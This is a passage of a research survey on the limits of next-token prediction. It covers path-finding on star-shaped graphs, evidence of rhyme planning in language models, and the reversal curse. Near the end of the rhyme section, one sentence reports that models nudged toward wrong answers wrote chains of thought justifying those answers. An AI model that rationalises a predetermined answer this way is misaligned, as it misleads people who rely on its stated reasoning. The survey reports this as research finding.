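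Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later solved the shuffled task with an ordinary one-directional model and next-token prediction. He used new graphs throughout training, which stops the network from memorising examples, and confirmed that the network still failed the original task. Several small changes to the training examples then let it solve the task on small graphs. One was to ask for the path to any node on an arm instead of always the last one. In the ten-node example, the network would have to name the first step towards 8, 2 or 7, depending on which node was the target. Other changes were to mix arms of different lengths or to replace some of the correct earlier nodes with random ones.

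The first two changes leave the shortcut available, so removing it is not necessary. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier versions of the same problem from which the network can build up to the full one. In his terms, the extra information in the prefix "adulterates" the supervision by turning most of the examples into practice at something else.

He also doubts that the task tests planning. In one experiment the network had to write out the first and last node of every arm, in a fixed order, before giving its answer. It still failed in 76 of 80 runs, typically because it couldn't match the first node of an arm with the last. The fixed order meant that it didn't have to choose between arms at that point, which suggests that the hard part is tracing an arm through shuffled pairs.

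Frydenlund concludes that the case against next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited. His results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task, but they don't remove the difference Huang and colleagues found when training networks on identical data with different objectives. All of his methods stopped working as the graphs grew, and asking for any node on an arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under conditions closer to the original. Next-token prediction seems to need more helpful data than some other objectives do. Ordinary text may often provide such data, because people write about both short and long versions of most problems.

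### Other objectives on the same graphs

Since 2024, several groups have used the star graph to test new objectives. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, argue that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too hard to be a good exercise. They add a second output that ranks the vocabulary by how soon each token will appear next. For the path 4 8 2 7, the correct ranking after 4 would put 8 first, then 2, then 7. They trained each network on 300,000 graphs:

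| Training objective | 3 arms, length 3 | 3 arms, length 5 | 5 arms, length 3 | 5 arms, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 33.8% | 32.5% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Next two tokens | 100% | 59.0% | 19.6% | 0.1% |
| Next four tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Next four tokens, DeepSeek's version | 100% | 33.6% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Next token and order of later tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

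The networks that predicted several tokens were larger, which could have helped them. The token-order network was the same size as the standard one, so its advantage can't come from extra parameters. On the largest graphs, the standard network scored far below the 20% that guessing an arm would give, so it had not learned to follow the connections reliably either. This failure was broader than the one Bachmann and Nagarajan describe.

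*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the output as it is and adds a training target inside the network. While the main network learns to predict the next token, a small second network learns to predict the main network's next internal state from the current one and the next token. This pushes the main network to keep information about the rest of the text in each state. The main network solved nearly 100% of graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five and seven arms of seven.

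Teoh and colleagues point out that scores from different papers are hard to compare. They used the original set-up, with 200,000 fixed graphs and 100 possible node numbers. Two rival methods did worse in this set-up than in their own papers, which used 50 node numbers and generated new graphs at every training step. With a fixed set, a network can memorise the first step for each training graph, and with more possible numbers it sees each one less often. Such differences may partly explain why two-token prediction was enough for Huang and colleagues but mostly failed for Zuhri and colleagues, who used only 30 node numbers, along with more arms and fewer graphs.

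The new objectives also help on other tasks that require looking ahead, though by very different amounts. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by computing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. In Teoh and colleagues' version, standard training got 33.1% of problems right and next-latent prediction got up to 58.7%. Most calculation errors came in the last equation, where a network that had chosen poor first steps often wrote a false equation with the target as its answer. In Huang and colleagues' version, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. They found a much larger gain, from 10.4% to 87.5%, when the network had to find values that made logical formulas true.

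### When the model has memorised the graph

In all the experiments above, each prompt contains a new graph. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, instead trained each network to memorise a single graph, with up to 10,000 arms. The training data included every connection in the graph, in both directions, and complete paths to three quarters of the end nodes. The networks then had to write the paths to the remaining end nodes with no graph in the prompt.

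A model trained with standard next-token prediction succeeded, with up to 100% accuracy on graphs of about 50,000 nodes. Mamba also succeeded. Both models learned to name the first node even without training on the rest of the path, where a random guess would have been right about once in 10,000 tries. GPT-2 Large could not learn this same isolated first step when the graph was in the prompt and had only two arms.

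Nagarajan helped to design the original task. The argument behind it assumes that a network stores connections as separate facts and has to look them up one after another, and this result shows that the assumption can be wrong. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the networks instead gave similar internal representations to all the nodes on an arm, including arms for which they had never seen a complete path. To find the first step towards an end node, a network then only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose representation is most like the end node's. When the researchers froze the representations so that this arrangement could not form, the networks failed.

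A network can't form such an arrangement in advance for a graph that first appears in the prompt. The failure may therefore affect problems posed in the prompt more than questions about things that appear many times in a model's training data. So far the evidence for this comes only from artificial graphs.

### Writing out the search

A model that is allowed to write before it answers can avoid the problem by listing the path backwards and then copying it in the right order. In Frydenlund's experiments, networks learned this easily when the training examples showed it. When they were allowed to list the nodes of the path in any order, they did not learn to list them backwards.

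How well a network learns from written steps can depend on the method those steps follow. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small Transformers to find the route with the lowest total weight through graphs arranged in layers. Without written steps, the networks did not learn to solve large new graphs. With written steps, they learned better from a depth-first search than from a more efficient search. The efficient search, which took 33 steps on average, finds the best route to every node in one layer before moving to the next. The depth-first search, which took 58, follows one route to the end, then goes back and revises its results when it finds a better one.

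When trained on the same number of tokens, the networks that imitated the depth-first search did better on new graphs, although they had seen fewer examples. Length alone doesn't explain this, because a search that explored in random order took 43 steps and gave the worst results of the three, and padding the efficient search with repeated steps did not help. The networks were also more confident about each next token in the depth-first searches, probably because each step usually continues the one before it.

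Alberghi and colleagues attribute this to a bias in next-token predictors. The finding is consistent with Malach's theorem that next-token prediction can teach any efficient procedure if the text spells out suitable steps. It also shows that some correct ways of spelling out the steps are easier to learn than others. But they trained every network with the same objective, so networks trained with another objective might have learned the same searches more easily too.

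### Evidence from language models in use

No published study appears to have traced an error of a deployed language model to this mechanism. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test models as large as Llama 2, and that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. They conjecture that it would harm storytelling. Suppose a hero's friend betrays him early in a novel and later turns out to have been a double agent. The author planned the betrayal with the explanation in mind. A model trained on the novel is given the betrayal before it predicts the explanation, so it can learn to explain the betrayal without learning why the author included it. It might then write arbitrary twists and contrived explanations. Nobody has tested this directly, and language models can plan ahead in at least some kinds of writing, such as rhyming verse.

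In the closest thing to a test on ordinary text, Zuhri and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens of the same web text, using different objectives. Predicting several tokens at once, which had solved some of the star graphs, gave lower accuracy than standard training on seven of nine general benchmarks. Adding a token-order objective gave higher accuracy on seven of the nine, in five cases by less than 1.5 points. The largest gain, from 24.3% to 30.9%, was on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts and involves no obvious planning. Teoh and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in models with 1.3 billion parameters, whose average score rose from 58.8% to 59.2%.

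If the star-graph failure caused many everyday errors, training objectives that fix it should bring larger gains. But these benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, so they could miss problems with planning. The models were also small compared with commercial ones.

Some commercial developers have moved away from pure next-token prediction. DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict a few tokens ahead, and reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. It would be hard to blame such a model's errors on teacher forcing without knowing how the model would have performed if trained differently. Convincing evidence would require two large models trained on the same text, one with and one without an objective that looks ahead, and a common task in which an early word depends on a later one. If teacher forcing is the cause, the model without that objective should fail mainly at the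 early word and do well once given it.

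## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

People who write rhyming verse often choose the rhyme first and then build a line that leads to it. A system that only ever considered the next word could not do this. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) attributed several of GPT-4's mistakes in arithmetic and writing to a similar inability to plan ahead, which it connected to next-word prediction. For example, the researchers asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last sentence repeated the words of the first in reverse order and was still grammatical. GPT-4 opened with an ordinary sentence that made no sense backwards, so the ending failed.

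Wyatt and colleagues make the same complaint about a shorter task. They write that a model asked how many words its answer contains will almost always miscount because it can't see ahead. "This answer contains five words" would be correct, but the model has to determine by the time it writes "five" that exactly one more word will follow.

Mistakes like these show only that a model did not plan during a particular task. Experiments on rhyming couplets suggest that some models trained to predict the next token do plan.

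### Why next-token training can reward looking ahead

A model sometimes has to look ahead to predict the next token well. A LessWrong forum discussion, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars. To choose "An" over "A", the model needs some idea of the noun that follows. Similarly, a human poet's line in a couplet usually leads up to its rhyme, so a model that can guess the rhyme will also predict the words before it more accurately.

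Training can also reward a computation that only helps later. At each position in a text, the network computes a set of internal activations, and the attention mechanism lets later positions read them. Write hᵢ for the activations at position i, ℓᵢ for the loss on the token that the network predicts there, and L for the total loss. A small change in hᵢ affects L by

∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂hᵢ

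The gradient at a token's activations includes a term from the loss on the next token and terms from the losses on later tokens, and the optimiser uses all of them to adjust the weights. Teacher forcing fixes the earlier tokens but not the activations, so a network can lower its loss on the tenth token by computing something useful at the second.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* They distinguish "pre-caching", where a network computes something now because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps with the next token also happens to help later. To separate the two, they trained some networks "myopically" by deleting every term in the sum except the first. A myopic network can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to help predict later tokens.

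The first experiment used an artificial task that strongly favours pre-caching. The network received a random number x at each position and usually had to repeat it, but occasionally had to output the sum of sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Because the network had only two layers, it could compute this sum much better by working out each sine as the number arrived and adding them up later. An ordinary network learned to do this even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time, although each sine then had about a 90% chance of never being used. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

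The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. A small GPT-2 trained from scratch reached a loss of 3.28, and a myopic version reached 3.40. A network that could read only the current token scored 5.33, so most of the benefit of context did not depend on pre-caching. The myopic network did slightly better at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

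Wu and colleagues also found that the gap widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. That trend is harder to interpret because these models had ordinary training before the myopic training began. The myopic training could have caused some of the gap by disrupting what they had learned.

A network can also compute information early even when training doesn't reward it for doing so. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that a Transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to detect something because this helps at one position, it may detect it everywhere. Finding information about a later word inside a model is therefore evidence of planning only if changing that information alters what the model writes.

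### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense. To check, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features", patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate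 words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers tested this by changing features inside the model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, they could make the model end the line with "green". They repeated this last change at each position in the prompt, and it affected the final word only at the line break.

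The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. This is important evidence for planning, because a model could store a rhyme early without using it to choose the words that lead up to it.

The team then added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" or the path of "a lone white rabbit". In another poem the "rabbit" feature produced "a timid hare", so it may represent the animal as well as the word.

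The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or their imitation network had missed it. They say that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their case studies from its successes.

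Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar plan to end a couplet with "rabbit". The evidence is a written description of the model's activations, produced by another model. Training rewards descriptions that let a network reconstruct the activations, but doesn't directly check that the descriptions are true, so they are weaker evidence than changing a feature and seeing the line change.

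### Measuring plans across open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments, because the model and the imitation network are both private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, devised a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that ended in ten different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the lines with each rhyme and calculated the difference:

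steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

Adding this vector at a single token of an "-ing" line usually made the model rhyme with "-ight" instead. In nearly all the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The vector could also change words before the rhyme. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, originally completed one line as "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

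Maar and colleagues also measured whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the line led up to "trick", the model should often supply "trick" or a word that rhymes with it, even without the first line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

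These results help separate the effects of next-token training from those of post-training. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through both, so its planning could have come from either. Maar and colleagues tested models with and without instruction tuning wherever both versions were available, and found signs of planning in both. The instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher, which suggests that instruction tuning strengthens an ability the models already had.

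Most of these plans seem to be for a sound more than a particular word. When the researchers tried to make a model end the line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge in larger models.

### Planning ahead or looking back

Some of the steering results have a simpler explanation than planning. A model could start the second line before selecting a rhyme, then attend to the end of the first line when it needs one and select a word that fits. Changing the activations on the last word of the first line would then change the rhyme, because the model uses those activations to select it. Steering on that word worked in all of Maar and colleagues' models, but steering at the line break, where Haiku's plan appeared, had a strong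 effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes recovered the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in the larger models of all three families they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other poem's rhyme in up to 63% of lines. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it had almost no effect, while replacing the activations on the rhyme word worked well. These models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there.

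Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, likewise found no plan at the line break in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without replacement. Adding a word's feature at the line break usually made the new line start with that word, and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result generalises, since both the models and the imitation networks were much smaller than Anthropic's.

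A model that looks back for its rhyme could still use that rhyme to choose a few words in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for this in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. As a model approached the end of a line, features for the line's end became active and made it retrieve the rhyme from the line above. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line altered the rhyme in the larger models, but the words they wrote after this change made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. Only a few couplets showed signs of a short plan, such as preparing the phrase "in the night".

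This can be consistent with Maar and colleagues' finding that every model they tested, including Qwen3 models, prepares for its rhyme. Their test detects any preparation above chance, even if it affects only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information mattered mainly towards the end of the line. The evidence therefore supports some planning in all of these models, but whole-line planning in only a few, if any.

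### Easy words that depend on later ones

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the choice between "a" and "an", which requires planning only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen3 14B usually got such cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a", the more common article. In the models that sometimes succeeded, suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening them could correct mistakes. The same changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the model would have chosen it anyway.

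In a similar test with "is" and "are", smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They had failed to use the result of the subtraction one word earlier, when choosing the verb.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to learn to plan. If a model predicts "are" where the training text has "is", it incurs a small loss on that word, but the text then supplies "is" and the model can predict "1" as usual. They expect more pressure to plan under reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own mistakes. They didn't test either idea, but the larger Qwen3 models learned to choose the right article under the same kind of training, so the objective at most made the skill harder to learn.

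### Why a couplet is easier than a star-shaped graph

The rhyme experiments refute the claim that next-token training makes a model look only one token ahead. They are compatible with the failure on the star-shaped graphs, because a couplet is a much more forgiving task. The prompt already contains the sound to match, many words have that sound, and a model that begins a line without a plan can often still find a rhyme. In the graph, only one first step is correct. GPT-4's reversible poem was more like the graph task, since few opening sentences also make sense backwards.

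How far ahead a network looks also depends on its training data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that networks trained on text from artificial grammars mainly hold information about the next few tokens. Networks trained with the same next-token objective on path-finding tasks hold much more information about later tokens.

An ability to plan doesn't remove the bias towards probable answers either. In a couplet, the rhyming word is usually also a likely one, so the plan and the bias lead to the same text. In the cipher and puzzle errors, a plan to reach the correct answer would conflict with the bias, but a model could also plan towards the familiar wrong answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards incorrect answers, and the models often wrote chains of thought that justified those answers. They interpret this as planning too,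 with the model choosing its answer before it begins reasoning.

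## Learning "A is B" and failing to answer "B is A"

The rhyme experiments show that next-token training can prepare a model for words it has yet to write, but it is much worse at teaching a model to get from the end of a sentence back to its beginning. Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer "Who was the first woman in space?" Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't if their training text always put her name first.

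### Facts about invented people

To control what the models were trained on, Berglund and colleagues made up people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first and 30 in both orders, and reworded each one 30 times per order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, which means they continued its next-token training on a small new set of texts.

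When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts with the description first, and the exact description 50.0% of the time for facts with the name first. When the questions reversed the order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

Given a description, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set, so a better decoding rule would not have helped. Training on some facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the models that such sentences are reversible, made no difference, and neither did using a larger set of 40,000 training texts.

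The same models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 did so at least 96% of the time. The prompt contains both the name and the description, so the network can copy the name, much as it copies words when it reverses a list. When the fact is only in the weights, the network has to produce the name from the description alone, and training had not built that connection.

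### Real people and recent models

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked it to name a child of each parent it had identified, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten tries as a success.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. Outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and the test included only parents it had already named, which favours naming the parent over naming the child. Post-training may also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals. But the first Llama models, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

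More recent models still do worse on reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyses 4 million responses from 13 models and finds that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the paper's benchmark. The models often failed to recall facts they had stored, disproportionately when the facts were rare or the questions were reversed. Letting a model think before answering recovered a substantial share of these facts. This may be because a model can use its chain of thought to list likely people and check each one by recalling the fact in the direction it learned.

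### Why the loss never rewards A after B

The explanation based on the objective is short. For a text of two tokens, A and then B, the training loss is

L = − log p(A) − log p(B | A)

Training lowers this loss by making A more likely at the start of the sentence and B more likely after A. The loss doesn't include the probability of A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step adds some information about B to the network's representation of A. A more symmetrical learner would also add information about A to its representation of B, but doing so wouldn't lower the loss on this sentence.

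Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove a version of this failure for a one-layer left-to-right network that starts with no associations. As the network trains on A followed by B, its probability for B after A approaches 1, while its probability for A after B stays exactly at chance.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) generalize the problem in *The Factorization Curse*. By the chain rule, p(A) × p(B | A) should equal p(B) × p(A | B). A network can get the first product right and the second badly wrong because it was trained only on the first. They call this an inherent failure of next-token prediction.

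This failure is consistent with the earlier point that a next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts. If no training text puts B before A, a perfect predictor of those texts may continue B in any way. The network has the information needed to answer, since a program could compute the probability of the description after each invented name and pick the name that gives the highest probability. But the network does not run this search when it predicts a single token.

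Models may instead fail because they haven't learned which relations are inverses of each other, such as "father" and "son". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) notes that most earlier tests point to the order of the names but don't fully rule out this explanation. After training on "A is the father of B", answering "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in the trained order, while answering "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation and reverses the names. Berglund and colleagues trained models on a sentence that named the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models then failed to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", which doesn't require an inverse relation.

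### Facts that text states in only one order

If the next-token loss causes the failure, models should be able to reverse facts that their training text states both ways. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that training text states most common facts both ways but many rare facts only one way, because a few facts get most of the mentions. As an illustration, if each mention of a fact had a one-in-five chance of using the less usual order, a fact mentioned 30 times would have about a 0.1% chance of never appearing in that order, compared with 80% for a fact mentioned once.

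A language model may recall even very common text in only one direction. In 2024, GPT-4 could identify the line that follows a given line of the American national anthem, but it gave the wrong line when Golovneva and colleagues asked which came before.

Whether a model can reverse a fact depends on how often its training text reverses that particular fact. Golovneva and colleagues trained a network on artificial facts, half of which appeared in both orders, and it scored 0% at reversing the other half. Practice at reversing some facts therefore did not enable the network to reverse others, whereas GPT-4 could decode new messages in a cipher whose shift was common.

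### Training on reversed text

Golovneva and colleagues then trained models on every text twice, once as written and once back to front. Reversing the words one by one turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". So they also tried keeping names intact, and cutting the text at random into short chunks and reversing the order of the chunks. On the artificial facts, the method mattered most for long names:

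| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Plus reversal with names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus reversal in chunks of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |

Fine-tuning on reversed chunks also let a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 name 99.0% of Berglund and colleagues' invented people from their descriptions, compared with 0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The effect was much smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with reversed text. It named the celebrity child of a given parent on the first try 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a standard model trained with the same computing budget.

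All these models learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so their success implies that the failure comes more from the order of the text than from predicting one token at a time. The path-finding networks that wrote their paths backwards support the same conclusion.

Models trained on biographies of invented people still could not name a person from a birth date alone, whichever kind of reversal was used in training. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, so the models had learned to predict it from those details together and never from the date by itself. This failure would be expected if a model learns only the particular predictions it was trained to make.

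### Filling in hidden names

A network that learns to fill in hidden tokens can be trained to predict a name from any part of the surrounding text. In Kitouni and colleagues' simplest test, networks memorised pairs of two-token codes. A left-to-right network always recalled the second code from the first but never the first from the second. A network trained with a fixed share of the tokens hidden, like the older model BERT, scored 21% in one direction and 22% in the other. A network trained with a share that varied at random from text to text, which makes it a kind of masked diffusion model, scored 100% in both directions.

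Hiding a fixed share of the text works badly partly because it often leaves some of a name visible, so the network gets little practice at producing the whole name. Kitouni and colleagues used a different architecture for each objective in their main comparison, but report consistent results with one architecture for all of them.

Varying the share also let the network name 68% of the people from their birth dates, though it needed many more passes through the data than it did to learn the forward direction. The benefit was smaller on Wikipedia text, where accuracy on reversed questions rose from 4.3% to 7.9% while accuracy on forward questions fell from 14% to 11%.

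*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a similar contrast between larger models. GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, reversed about 80% of the facts that were stated with the name first, while Llama reversed none. Fine-tuning Llama with a different objective raised its score by about 70 points. The paper concludes only that the objective is one of several contributing factors.

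Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, narrowed down which predictions a model must practice to reverse a fact. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model, on examples that showed a fact with some words hidden and then the same fact in full. When the name was hidden, Gemma had to predict it after reading the description. After this training, it reversed 45.0% of the test facts about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the name, Gemma reversed none, and BERT's rate fell from 86.4% to zero.

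Gemma still read from left to right and had a next-token loss. The result depended on whether it ever had to predict A with B already in its context, which is what should matter if the loss explains the failure.

### What masked diffusion owes to its architecture

Jeon and colleagues found a gap in this explanation. Hiding the first word of "Power is Knowledge" trains a network to fill in "(blank) is Knowledge". The reversed question is "Knowledge is (blank)", which the network was not trained to complete. The objective doesn't explain why learning the first should help with the second.

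Their answer involves how a Transformer stores and retrieves associations. In a one-layer network, the score for A as the missing word is a weighted sum over the tokens xₖ in the text:

score(A) = Σₖ αₖ × Y(A, xₖ)

Y(A, B) is how strongly the token B supports A as the answer, and αₖ is the attention weight from the blank to the token at position k. Training on "(blank) is B" increases Y(A, B). In most current architectures, a token's position affects only the attention weights αₖ, so Y(A, B) is the same when B comes before the blank. The network still has to attend to B in its new position. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two orders tend to rise and fall together, but their proof for the most common way of encoding position assumes a statistical pattern that real models may not have.

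They tested this by training one-layer networks to fill in a masked lower-case letter that always came before its capital, then testing them with the capital first. The objective and data stayed the same, and only the method of encoding position varied. With RoPE, the method in most current language models, networks got 99.3% right in the trained order and 43.1% in reverse. ALiBi, which adjusts attention for distance in a simpler way, gave 99.7% and 99.8%. An older method, which mixes position into each token's representation, gave 98.3% and 11.5%. The architecture therefore largely determined how much a network gained from masking.

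Architecture alone isn't enough, though. The left-to-right Llama and Qwen models also use RoPE. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on facts in one direction and tested them in the reverse direction. LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models. T-REx is a collection of general facts.

| Model | Parent–child facts, reversed | Child–parent facts, reversed | T-REx, as trained | T-REx, reversed |
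|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

These models also differ in their pretraining data, so the table is a less controlled comparison than the small experiments. Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may be why it did worse than LLaDA on T-REx. Jeon and colleagues included Qwen 3.5 to test whether a model built for reasoning would avoid the reversal curse, but they limited answers to 32 tokens. That is too short for much reasoning, so the model's failure doesn't conflict with the finding that thinking helps models recall facts.

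### One person, two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to inconsistency and entanglement in how a network represents the people and things that a text mentions.

Inconsistency means that a network represents the same entity differently depending on the entity's role. When it reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers combine the tokens of the name into a representation of Tom Smith. When it has to produce "Tom Smith" as an answer, its upper layers build another one. If training doesn't connect the two, the network can't use what it learns about Tom Smith as a subject when he is the answer.

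Entanglement means that learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others. Suppose that a layer produces the representations a and b of two people from activity patterns α and β. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss for a and b, a training step of size η changes a by

Δa = − η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The second term comes from the other person. It is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap, and people with similar names tend to have overlapping patterns. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap α·β is 0.5, a correction meant for b also moves a, but half as far.

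To test whether names were the problem, Wang and Sun first gave each entity a single learned vector of its own instead of a name. They trained standard left-to-right Transformers to predict the second entity in a fact from the first and the relation. The training data included both directions of the facts about one group of entities but only one direction of each fact about another group. The networks reversed the second group's facts well, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and surname, standard networks reversed none of the facts.

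This is the strongest evidence against the view that the loss alone explains the failure. The networks without names succeeded even though they also were never trained to predict A from B for the test facts.

Wang and Sun then tried to repair the networks that used names. They used JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), a design in which a network predicts an internal representation of what comes next instead of the tokens themselves. The same lower layers produced an entity's representation whether the entity was the subject or the answer, which made its representations in the two roles consistent. These networks could reverse facts, but they did worse as they got deeper and as more entities shared a first name or surname. With 20 entities sharing each name, accuracy in some deep networks fell almost to zero, as one would expect from entanglement.

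Making the layers wider helped only slightly. Replacing one layer with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, helped a lot. A memory layer did not help standard networks, so it was useful only once the representations were consistent.

Wang and Sun acknowledge that this design relies heavily on human scaffolding. The designer has to know in advance where in the text and the network each entity's representation forms. The memory layer also relies on every name in their data referring to exactly one entity. It would hinder a model from learning that two names refer to the same person, so the design is not yet suitable for training on ordinary text.

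### Whether the two accounts compete

Wang and Sun regard reversed text and masked objectives as workarounds, because the network still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence for this in models that had learned to reverse facts. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe given the difference between two statements' activations also couldn't distinguish a fact's reverse from certain other facts or, in Gemma, even from unrelated ones. The models seemed to have stored the two directions separately, although a probe this simple could miss a more complicated link.

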